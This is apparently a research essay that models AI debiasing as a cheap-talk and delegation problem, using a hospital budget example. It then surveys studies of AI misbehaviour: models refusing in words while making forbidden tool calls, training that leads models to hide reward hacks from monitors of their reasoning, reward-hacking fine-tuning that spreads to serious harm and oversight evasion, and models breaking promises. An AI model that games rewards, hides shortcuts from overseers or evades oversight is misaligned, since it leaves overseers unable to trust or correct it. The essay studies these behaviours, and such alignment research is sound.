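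One of their examples has six equally likely states, each described by two aspects. The receiver wants to accept a proposal in three of them, and the sender wants it accepted in five. A sender who can choose which aspect to reveal gets the proposal accepted in all five, so the receiver makes the wrong decision in two of the six states. If the receiver insists on always seeing the first aspect, it makes the wrong decision in only one.

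Antić and Chakraborty's result differs from Carroll and Egorov's because a different party controls the evidence. Carroll and Egorov's receiver randomly chooses what to check after hearing the report, while Antić and Chakraborty's sender picks the fact that best supports its recommendation. A hospital that always audits medicines is therefore better protected than one that lets the agent choose which records to show, but the audit still provides no information about prevention.

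An occasional special study of prevention could expose lies that the pharmacy's records can't. Suppose the right budgets are 0.7 and 0.4, both biases are 0.5, and the director would again set both budgets at zero after discovering a lie. The agent's best lie adds 0.5 to the prevention figure, which reduces its loss by 0.25 if nobody finds out but raises it by 1.75 if the study exposes the lie. A study in one year out of eight, chosen at random after the agent reports, is enough to deter this lie. If both budgets should be 0.1, however, cutting them to zero is a weak punishment, and the hospital would need a study in more than half of all years.

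## What if the principal does not know which bias remains?

Most of the rules so far require the director to know the agent's bias vector. The pharmacy's records show only the bias on medicines, so the director may have to guess the bias on prevention.

### Asking the wrong question

Suppose an audit finds that an untrained adviser has a bias of 0.3 on medicines, and the director assumes the same bias on prevention, where it is 0.7. The director asks the adviser for the right medicines budget minus the right prevention budget, then divides a total of 1 so that the two budgets differ by that amount. If the right budgets are 0.6 for medicines and 0.4 for prevention, the adviser would like 0.9 and 1.1. The closest it can get with a total of 1 is 0.4 and 0.6, so it reports a difference of −0.2 instead of 0.2. The director then gives the larger budget to prevention, although medicines needs more.

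In general, if the director's decisions lie along a line with unit direction d, the adviser's favourite point on the line is b·d away from the point an honest report would lead to. When the guessed bias vector is at an angle φ to the true one, this distance is |b| sin φ, and the misreport adds |b|² sin²φ to the error, or slightly less near the ends of the scale. In the example, a guess that is off by 22 degrees raises the total error from 0.083 to 0.160, barely better than the 0.167 from ignoring the adviser.

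Successful training removes this problem. If b1 is zero, the bias vector lies along the prevention axis whatever b2 is, so the adviser reports the medicines figure honestly. The director does not need to know the size or sign of the remaining bias. This advantage of partial debiasing does not appear in comparisons that assume the biases are known.

The director does need to know that the training worked. Suppose the biases were (b, b), training either removed the first or did nothing, and the director takes answers at face value. Asking for the medicines figure adds b² to the error if the training failed, while asking for the difference adds b²/2 if the training succeeded. The medicines question is therefore better if the probability of failure is below 1/3. With that question, the pharmacy's records will also later reveal a failure.

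Not knowing b2 can even make advice about prevention more informative. Suppose the trained adviser's prevention bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3. The adviser could convey nothing about prevention if the director knew which, but if the director does not know, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser says "high" or "low" and the director sets prevention at 0.66 or 0.34. An adviser that wants to overspend says "high" when θ2 is above 0.2, and one that wants to underspend says it only when θ2 is above 0.8. The prevention error is 0.058, compared with 0.083 if the director knew the sign of the bias. Chakraborty and Harbaugh cite a proof by Li and Madarász that revealing the bias always hurts communication when its direction is uncertain.

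### When an adviser is merely indifferent

Uncertainty about which bias remains does more damage when the adviser's preferences don't depend on the facts. One example is the salesperson who values product A's rating four times as much as B's and, in equilibrium, gains equally from praising either product.

Now suppose the customer knows only that the weight on A, w, is between 3.9 and 4.1, and no single value has positive probability. Praise for A leaves A's rating 0.12 higher and B's 0.48 lower than praise for B does, so it is worth 0.12(w − 4) more to the salesperson. A salesperson with w above 4 therefore always praises A, and one with w below 4 always praises B. The message depends only on w, so the customer learns nothing about the products from it and should ignore it. Rotating the line doesn't help, because any two different pairs of ratings are equally attractive for at most one value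 of w.

*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics (2021) that no informative equilibrium in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model survives when the principal is uncertain about the adviser's preferences, however narrow the range of possible preferences. *Robust Communication* (2025) attributes this fragility to the adviser's indifference between its messages.

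Chakraborty and Harbaugh had reached more favourable conclusions in their robustness checks, because they gave particular preferences a positive probability. Their first check assumes fewer possible kinds of adviser than issues. Suppose a salesperson with three products, A, B and C, weights their ratings either (4, 1, 1) or (1, 4, 1). If praise for C raises C's rating by five points for every point it takes from each of the others, both kinds are indifferent. Their proof guarantees that such a comparison exists. If a third kind with weights (1, 1, 4) were also possible, no comparison would leave all three indifferent.

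The second check allows many kinds of adviser but makes one of them very likely. Suppose there are two products, and the salesperson values both equally with probability 90% but otherwise values A four times as much as B. A salesperson who values both equally says truthfully which is better, while one who favors A always praises A. The customer therefore discounts praise for A a little, rating A at 0.64 and B at 0.36 instead of 0.67 and 0.33, and still believes praise for B. The total error rises only from 0.111 to 0.121.

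A director probably couldn't assign a positive probability to one exact set of preferences in an AI system, so Diehl and Kuzmics's assumption seems to fit the hospital better. But the incentive to lie that destroys their equilibria is tiny. With w = 4.1, always praising A adds only 0.012 to the salesperson's payoff of about 2.5. A slight dislike of lying, like the one many experts showed in Chung and Harbaugh's experiment, would be enough to preserve honesty.

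### When the listener knows but the analyst does not

Steg and colleagues instead ask whether an equilibrium exists only because of a convenient simplification. In their model, the listener knows the adviser's preferences exactly, but those preferences may depend slightly on the facts. The economist studying the game is the one who is uncertain about the preferences.

Steg and colleagues call an equilibrium *robust* if, arbitrarily close to the adviser's original preferences, there is a whole region of preferences that supports nearly the same outcome. They don't require the equilibrium to survive every small change in preferences, because only payoffs that need no communication would meet that requirement. They proved that with two possible states, the adviser's best equilibrium payoff is always robust.

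In Lipnowski and Ravid's think tank example, the equilibrium survives some small changes in payoffs but not others. The think tank gets 1 if the lawmaker passes reform 1 and 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, and the lawmaker follows a recommendation of reform 2 only half the time. Suppose the think tank now gets 2.1 from reform 2 when that reform is the good one. When reform 1 is good, both recommendations are still worth 1, so the think tank remains willing to recommend either. When reform 2 is good, recommending it is worth 1.05, so the think tank strictly prefers to be honest. If the payoff were 1.9 instead, recommending reform 2 would be worth only 0.95, so the think tank would recommend reform 1 instead and the equilibrium would collapse.

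In the original game, the think tank can get any payoff between 0 and 1 in some equilibrium, but only 0 and 1 are robust. At the intermediate payoffs, the think tank must be indifferent between its two messages whichever reform is good. Once its preferences depend on which reform is good, the lawmaker generally can't keep it indifferent in both cases.

A third possibility is that the listener has some information of its own, as a director might from national statistics on prevention. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) studies this case, again with two states. It shows that the adviser's best equilibrium survives a very weak private signal only if it conveys nothing or has a message that reveals a state with certainty. The think tank's equilibrium meets this condition, because the think tank recommends reform 1 only when reform 1 is good. In another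 of the paper's examples, neither message is conclusive, so the adviser can no longer get its best payoff of 3 once the listener has any private signal, although an equilibrium worth 2 can survive.

An adviser that shares the director's goal on medicines is much less fragile than any of these, because a small stray preference shifts its report only slightly. A developer who wants dependable reports on medicines should therefore train the agent to care about their accuracy.

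### Discretion when the agent's bias is unknown

A principal who delegates can look for the rule that does best against the worst agent it might face. Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* finds this rule for a principal who knows how the facts are distributed but not what the agent wants. If the principal knows only that the agent prefers higher decisions when the facts are higher, the agent should rank the decisions, and each rank should get an amount set in advance. If the agent has a quadratic loss and the same unknown bias on every decision, the rule should fix the sum of the decisions. If the agent may also exaggerate or compress differences, the rule should fix the sum of the squared decisions as well, as a school does when it fixes both the average and the spread of its grades.

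Frankel calls these rules *aligned delegation* because, under them, every agent the principal considers possible behaves as if it shared the principal's preferences. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, give a short argument for the fixed total. An agent with an extremely large bias cares only about the total, so it would always pick the option with the highest total. The principal therefore can't let the total depend on the agent's report.

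For the hospital, a fixed total of 1 gives an error of 0.083 however large the common bias b is. Full discretion gives an error of 2b², which is lower when b is below about 0.20. A director who is confident that the bias is that small has no reason to fix the total.

Frankel's result requires the same bias on every decision, so it does not apply after partial debiasing. If the total stays fixed at 1 and the trained agent has a large enough prevention bias, it gives all the money to prevention. The total error is then 0.667, four times the error with no information.

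Zhang and Zhou's argument also suggests the right replacement. An agent with an extremely large prevention bias would always choose the option with the highest average prevention budget, so the average it chooses can't depend on the facts. The prevention error is then at least 1/12. The director can keep it at exactly 1/12 by fixing prevention at 1/2 and letting the agent set medicines freely, and this guarantee holds for any size or sign of b2.

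A director with some idea of b2 can do better with a cap. Suppose b2 is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. For a uniform fact, the best single cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, provided this is at least as high as the largest possible bias. Here the best cap is 0.71, slightly stricter than the 0.75 cap for the average bias, because large biases do disproportionate harm. The prevention error is 0.047, compared with an average of 0.042 if the director knew the bias and could adjust the cap to it. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, found that a principal who is sufficiently averse to large misses should offer every possible agent the same cap.

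### When the agent's priorities are unknown

The director may know both biases but not how much the agent cares about one budget relative to the other. Zhang and Zhou proved that in this case, if the facts are independent, a separate rule for each decision gives the best guarantee. Their worst case is an agent that cares about one decision first and considers the other only to break ties. Linking the decisions doesn't help with this agent because it would never give up anything on the first in return for more on the second.

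This uncertainty can make a shared cap harmful. With biases of 1/4, the cap of 1.15 on total spending gives an error of 0.064 if the agent weights the budgets equally, compared with 0.083 under separate caps. But if the agent puts medicines first, it takes what it wants there and leaves the remainder for prevention. The error under the shared cap then rises to about 0.19, more than the director would face by ignoring the agent, while the error under separate caps does not change.

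In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025) consider broader uncertainty. Their principal knows the agent's ideal decision in each state but not how the agent ranks the alternatives when that ideal is unavailable. They find that the best set of permitted decisions is then convex, meaning it has no gaps.

Gaps in what a rule permits are risky. Suppose the right amount for a single budget is 0.5, the agent wants 0.6, and the rule permits only 0.4 or 0.8. A director who doesn't know which of these the agent prefers must allow for a miss of 0.3, because the agent might choose 0.8. If the director permits everything from 0.4 to 0.8, the agent chooses 0.6 and the miss is 0.1. More generally, Alonso and colleagues show that any decision an agent might choose after the principal fills the gaps is a mixture of decisions it might have chosen before. Kleiner's non-convex rules for small biases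 therefore depend on knowing the agent's loss precisely.

Uncertainty can also favour discretion in a way other than filling gaps. Alonso and colleagues found that it can justify permitting decisions that would not be right for the principal in any state.

### When the distribution of the facts is unknown

*Prior-Free Delegation* reverses Frankel's assumptions, with a principal who knows the agent's biases but not how the facts are distributed. For a single budget with a bias of 1/4, the best rule gives an agent reporting the lowest need almost exactly the budget it wants. As the reported need rises, the rule sets the average budget further below the agent's ideal and adds random variation so that the agent reports truthfully. These two changes offset each other, so the director's expected loss is 0.059 for every need up to 0.75. Above that, every report leads to the same lottery, with an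 average budget of 0.875.

With several decisions, using a separate rule of this kind for each decision gives the best guarantee when each party's ideal depends on the facts in the same way for every decision. An extension allows some differences, but when the principal's ideal equals the facts and the biases are constant, the biases must still have the same absolute size. The extension therefore covers biases of (b, b) and (b, −b), but not (0, b).

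So partial debiasing breaks the condition. *Prior-Free Delegation* says only that linking might then help, but with equal weights one can show that it doesn't help here. Suppose the right medicines budget is always the same known amount. As when the distribution is known, moving the medicines budget away from that amount achieves nothing that randomizing the prevention budget couldn't, and no rule for prevention alone can guarantee an error below 0.059. Separate rules already guarantee an error of at most 0.059, since the trained agent makes no error on medicines.

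This reasoning applies only when a bias is exactly zero and the weights are equal. If training shrinks the medicines bias without removing it, linking might still improve the guarantee. It certainly can if the director cares very little about medicines. With a weight of 0.02 on medicines and a prevention bias of 1/4, the earlier rule that adds risk to medicines for each unit of prevention keeps the director's expected loss at or below 0.01 in every state. But the director must know how strongly the agent dislikes errors in medicines to use that rule.

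### Does training still move errors to prevention?

When the director knew the biases, training could make prevention worse because it removed the benefit of linking the budgets. A director who lacks some information may not have been able to link them safely even before training. The table applies the rules above to an agent with biases of (b, b) before training and (0, b) after it. The last row gives the worst expected error over all distributions of the facts.

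| What the director does not know | Bias b | Prevention error before training | Prevention error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0.25 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| The size of b | any | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| How the agent weights the budgets | 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| How the facts are distributed | 0.25 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

When the agent's weights or the distribution of the facts are unknown, the director treats the budgets separately before and after training. In this case, training halves the total error and leaves the prevention error unchanged. When only the size of the common bias is unknown, the director relies on a fixed total before training. Training removes that option, which doubles the prevention error.

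## Does training AI systems on measured behaviour leave the rest untouched?

The comparisons so far have assumed that training removes the medicines bias and leaves the prevention bias as it was, but the hospital's training data can't guarantee this. Suppose the agent pads both budgets because raters once liked generous plans, and the developer trains it on the pharmacy's records until its medicines figures are right. The agent may have learned to stop padding budgets, which removes the prevention bias too. It may have learned only that medicines budgets should match what the pharmacy will record, which leaves the prevention bias unchanged. Or it may have learned to put the padding where nobody checks. The medicines figures are the same in all three cases, so the developer can't tell from the records what the agent has learned.

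Let the *spillover*, κ, be the change in the prevention bias per unit change in the medicines bias. Training that removes the medicines bias then turns (b1, b2) into (0, b2 − κb1). Partial debiasing is the case κ = 0. When both biases are positive, a positive spillover improves the unmeasured decision and a negative one makes it worse.

Even a small spillover matters. With both biases at 0.25 and the same limits on discretion as in the earlier comparison, partial debiasing raises the prevention error from 0.032 to 0.042. A spillover of about 0.16 would cancel that increase by lowering the prevention bias to 0.21. A spillover of −0.2 would raise the bias to 0.30 and the error to 0.054.

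### Why neglected tasks might get worse

Economists have long worried that rewarding one task harms another. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) studied employees who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure results on only some of them. In one example, a teacher paid by pupils' test scores may neglect the curiosity and creative thinking that the tests don't measure.

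A simplified version of their model shows the mechanism. An employee puts effort t1 into a measured task and t2 into an unmeasured one. Each unit of effort brings a satisfaction of m, and each unit on the measured task also earns a bonus of α. The cost of effort is (t1² + t2²)/2 + kt1t2, where a positive k means that work on one task makes the other more tiring. The employee's best choice is

t1 = m/(1 + k) + α/(1 − k²),

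t2 = m/(1 + k) − kα/(1 − k²).

If m is 0.6 and k is 0.5, an employee with no bonus puts 0.4 units of effort into each task. A bonus of 0.3 doubles effort on the measured task to 0.8 and halves effort on the unmeasured one to 0.2. If k is zero, the bonus doesn't change effort on the unmeasured task, and if k is negative, it raises effort on both. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that employers should reward a task less strongly when it competes with another that is hard to measure, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best.

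*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares writing a reward function to drafting a contract. Both require turning broad goals into rules that can be applied, which loses some of what was intended. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI agent in a world with limited resources, whose objective includes only some of the things its principal values. They give the exact conditions under which optimizing any such objective indefinitely makes the principal arbitrarily badly off.

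For example, suppose a hospital spends a share x of a fixed budget on medicines and the rest on prevention, and values the result at ln x + ln(1 − x). An agent that starts at x = 0.2 and has been told only that more medicine is better will keep raising x. The value to the hospital first rises from −1.83 to −1.39 at an even split, then falls to −2.41 at x = 0.9 and −4.62 at x = 0.99, and continues to fall without limit as x approaches 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the principal can do better by updating the objective over time or by including everything that matters in it.

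Optimization can go wrong even when the score omits nothing important. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a score that is correct except for a small reward for a useful intermediate step. In its main example, the final goal is worth M, but an agent that pursues it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the score also gives M/20 for being at the intermediate step, the agent gets a higher average score by staying there, so it never pursues the goal.

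Scoring the agent on the pharmacy's records is safer than scoring it on, say, how satisfied patients are with the supply of medicines. The squared miss on medicines is lowest at the right budget, so an agent that has reached that budget gains nothing by taking more money from prevention. With a satisfaction score, more spending on medicines would always look better.

If an agent has limited computing time, training it for accuracy on medicines could still lead it to read fewer of the records that bear on prevention. Its errors in the prevention budget would then be larger in both directions, even if its average overspending did not change, so an auditor looking only for bias would miss the problem.

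### How training differs from paying for results

A bonus changes an employee's behaviour only while someone is measuring it, and leaves the employee's preferences unchanged. Training changes the system that produces the behaviour, so an agent trained on the pharmacy's records can still set accurate medicines budgets in a hospital that keeps no records.

The side effects also have different causes. A bonus for a measured task harms an unmeasured one if the two compete for the employee's effort, and an employer can often judge in advance whether they do. Training an AI system on measured behaviour can change its unmeasured behaviour even if the two don't compete for anything, because the same network produces both. The size and sign of the spillover depend on how the network generalizes from its training examples, so they have to be found by experiment.

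### Good behaviour that does not carry over

Developers train language models not to express prejudice, and many models now appear unbiased on standard benchmarks. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such models with prompts based on the methods psychologists use to detect stereotypes from behaviour, and still found stereotypes. In *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues had reported a similar contrast between models' answers to direct questions about Black Americans and their judgments of speakers of African American English.

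Models that can act as well as talk show the same kind of gap. An AI agent acts through *tool calls*, structured commands to other software, for example to open a patient's file. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, requests for forbidden data in six regulated fields. All six sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden call. One model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried clinical data and exported a document. A third of the runs included instructions to check that each call was authorized, and 219 such contradictions still occurred in those runs.

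*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models that refuse a harmful request in chat still act on it when given tools. The researchers gave five open models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each model received each request twice, first as plain chat and then reworded, with tools that could place a trade or change a student's grade. Fixed rules flagged the forbidden tool calls. The last three columns of the table cover only requests that the model had refused in chat.

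| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all instructions | Unsafe call, neutral instructions | Unsafe call, with safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

The two models with the highest refusal rates in chat, Qwen and Llama, differ by more than a factor of two in how often they went on to make an unsafe call. Command R has the lowest rate of unsafe calls, mainly because it seldom uses tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

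These results are consistent with b2 staying fixed, but they don't establish it, because each study compares two behaviours of a model that has already been trained. A model that makes unsafe calls on half of the requests it refuses in chat might have made them on nearly all of those requests before safety training, in which case the training helped a good deal. The studies do show that good behaviour on the measured task is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

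Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the training. Cartagena and Teixeira cite Xu and colleagues, who found that aligning only a model's words or only its deeds had little effect on the other, although both were expressed in text. *ClawSafety* (2026), a study of AI agents, describes Plaut's finding that safety training survived later training for helpfulness. The spillover in that case was close to zero, where many people would have expected it to be negative.

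### When improvement spreads

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) ran an experiment close to the hospital's situation. They trained seven open models to refuse harmful requests in plain text and checked whether the models also stopped making harmful tool calls. The training set contained 80 harmful requests with written refusals, 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, and no tool calls. The test used 296 other harmful requests, each with a web address the model could open.

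In three models, the improvement spread beyond the measured behaviour. Harmful calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B (from 70%), 55 in Hermes-3 (from 85%) and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B (from 90%). All three still opened the page for at least 95% of harmless requests, so they had not simply stopped using the tool.

The results for the other four models were inconclusive. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped opening pages even for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B got stuck repeating fragments of tool calls. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its harmless calls fell to 81%. The hospital equivalent would be an agent that learned to cut every budget. Its average overspending on prevention would fall, but its prevention budgets would be no closer to the right amounts. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

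They also found that a low rate of harmful calls can hide harm elsewhere. Before any extra training, Mistral-7B opened the page for only 8% of harmful requests, which made it look like the safest of the seven. But it often answered from memory instead, and counting both routes, 67% of the requests ended in a harmful answer.

To see why the spillover varies, Nawal and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies written refusals and strengthened it as each model decided whether to call the tool. Compared with a random change of the same size, this cut harmful calls by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B and by 33 in Hermes-3, but raised them by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B. The link between the two behaviours therefore differs between models, even in direction, so a developer who has measured the spillover in one model can't assume it will be the same in another.

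Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test. In all five of their models, weaker activity of the refusal pattern was associated with unsafe calls. When they restored the activity to its level in chat, between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls disappeared, depending on the model. Most disappeared because the model made no call, and few because it made a safer one, so the pattern seems to affect mainly whether a model acts, and less how it acts.

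### When the rest gets worse

Training can also worsen behaviour that it does not measure. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after alignment training, and found that the training increased racial stereotypes in word association tasks, although the trained models appear unbiased when tested directly. The researchers suggest that when a context is ambiguous, trained models represent race less in the early stages of processing. This probably helps a model avoid overt prejudice, but it also fails to trigger the safeguards against subtler prejudice.

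Pressure on what a model writes can also hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that raise a model's score without doing the task properly) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

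In other experiments, the training itself rewarded bad behaviour, and the effect spread. The LessWrong post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes fine-tuning models to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, using only tasks where this did minor harm. Afterwards, the models exploited such flaws on 78% of tasks where doing so caused serious harm, up from 28%. Training on tasks without any oversight also raised the rate at which models evaded oversight from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and similarly structured, which probably helped the behaviour spread. *ClawSafety* summarizes a more surprising result by Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), in which models trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated ways.

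These last cases are positive spillovers in terms of κ, because both behaviours moved in the same direction. They are undesirable only because the trained behaviour was bad. The hospital's agent may have acquired its two biases this way, if raters who liked generous medicines budgets also taught it to be generous elsewhere. If a bias spread from one decision to another, training that corrects the first might also reduce the second, but none of these experiments tested this.

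The evidence so far doesn't support a single value for the spillover. I think it tends to be positive when one general tendency drives both behaviours and the training examples are varied enough to change that tendency. It is more likely to be zero or negative when the model can satisfy the measure more narrowly, such as by ignoring race or leaving shortcuts out of its written reasoning.

A developer can estimate spillover among the decisions it can measure. If a hospital has reliable records for ten budgets, the developer can train the agent on five of them and check whether the other five improve. This is evidence about prevention only if the agent treats prevention like the five budgets left out of training, and it may not if it has learned which kinds of budget have records. An occasional special study of prevention, before and after training, would test this more directly. Apollo Research's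 *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, and such measurements might eventually let developers predict spillover.

The prevention bias may also change after training ends. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models can acquire new biases from their own exploration.

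### Do language models act like the strategic adviser?

*Truthful AI Advisors* tested whether language models anticipate the director's response, as the theory's adviser does. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played the adviser in the one-decision game with a uniformly distributed state. In each game, the prompt gave the model the state, its bias and the payoffs, and the model sent one message. The study collected 39,569 messages.

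The models typically reported the state plus their bias, instead of sending the vague messages that equilibrium requires. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

The table shows how much information the messages carried, on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which often gave unusable answers. The last two columns apply the formulas from the one-budget case.

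| Bias | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models | Error in equilibrium | Error if the director accepts θ + b as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |

At these biases, even a director who believes every word does better with a literal adviser than with a strategic one.

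No model used the equilibrium intervals without a hint, but with one, some could work out the equilibrium, or at least reproduce it. When the prompt stated the right number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. When the prompt stated an impossible number, only Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the true intervals with any regularity, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

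The models had no reason to become vague, because the study's receiver was a statistical program fitted to the messages afterwards, and it learned to subtract whatever constant a model had added. Against such a receiver, a literal adviser with a bias of 0.12 has a loss of 0.0144, while one that reports the equilibrium intervals has a loss of 0.0496. The models also had no chance to respond to the subtraction by exaggerating more, the step that destroys exact communication in the theory. The experiment shows that these models don't become vague when told about a conflict of interest, but not what they would do if vagueness or further exaggeration lowered their loss.

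The fitted receiver also had a large set of reports paired with the true answers. The hospital has such pairs for medicines but not for prevention, so it could correct a literal adviser's medicines figures by subtraction, without training the adviser. If past records show that medicines figures run 0.2 too high, and the director has reason to think that prevention figures do too, reports of 0.9 and 0.6 can be corrected to 0.7 and 0.4. After training, the medicines figures no longer show any offset, and the old correction of 0.2 is still right for prevention only if the spillover from training was zero.

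### Conflicts of interest in other settings

Language models also act on a conflict of interest when an operator's instructions create one. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated an earlier study of chat assistants steered towards sponsored products, with twelve models and a hundred trials per model for each experiment. Its main estimate of how readily the models recommended those products was close to the original. But a user could escape the steering with a request of about thirty tokens (a sentence or two). The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in the two OpenAI models.

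A strategic adviser would look for a way to favour the sponsor in whatever format the user asked for, so it would be harder to deflect. These assistants seem to have followed the operator's hint until the user gave a more specific instruction. A director therefore has reason to ask for the prevention figure in several ways and see whether the answers agree.

Less reassuringly, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) finds that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. This doesn't contradict the literal reports in the cheap-talk game, because a promise about one's own future action differs from a report about a fact. But it does mean we can't conclude that language models generally mean what they say.

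The most informative experiments vary the reward for lying and look for a change in behaviour. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses this design in games where a model can announce its intended action before playing. It counts a false announcement as deception only if the model stands to gain from it, and makes small changes to the payoffs that alter the incentive to lie. These changes should affect a model's behaviour if it misreports strategically, but not if it misreports out of habit.

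Whether the literal or the strategic model fits an agent may depend more on how the agent was trained than on whether it can reason strategically. An agent that learned to overspend from raters who liked generous plans may produce high figures without anticipating what the director will do with them. The literal model fits such an agent well. The strategic model becomes more plausible if the agent is rewarded based on the budgets the director finally sets, because training then reinforces any misreport that survives the director's corrections. *Truthful AI Advisors* cites simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which learning programs trained inside the cheap-talk game conveyed less information as their bias grew.

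### Preferences and behaviour

Most of this evidence concerns only behaviour. In the cheap-talk and sponsorship experiments, the prompt supplied the conflict of interest, so the results show how models carry out a role and are weak evidence of any bias they acquired in training. The studies of stereotypes and tool calls do concern acquired tendencies, but a tendency doesn't necessarily reflect a preference in the theory's sense. For example, a model that refuses a request in words but still makes the tool call may have no stable ranking of the outcomes.

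The internal measurements by Sun, Gupta and Nawal and their colleagues go further because they identify activity that accompanies or influences a behaviour, but they don't show what the model would give up to get one outcome over another. The best evidence for something like a shared preference is that refusals spread to tool calls in three of Nawal and colleagues' models, even though the training examples contained no tool calls to imitate.

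The case for delegation depends on whether the trained agent shares the director's goal on medicines or is indifferent to it. None of these experiments tested whether a model would accept a less favourable outcome on one decision to keep another accurate, so they do not show which of the two agents partial debiasing would produce.
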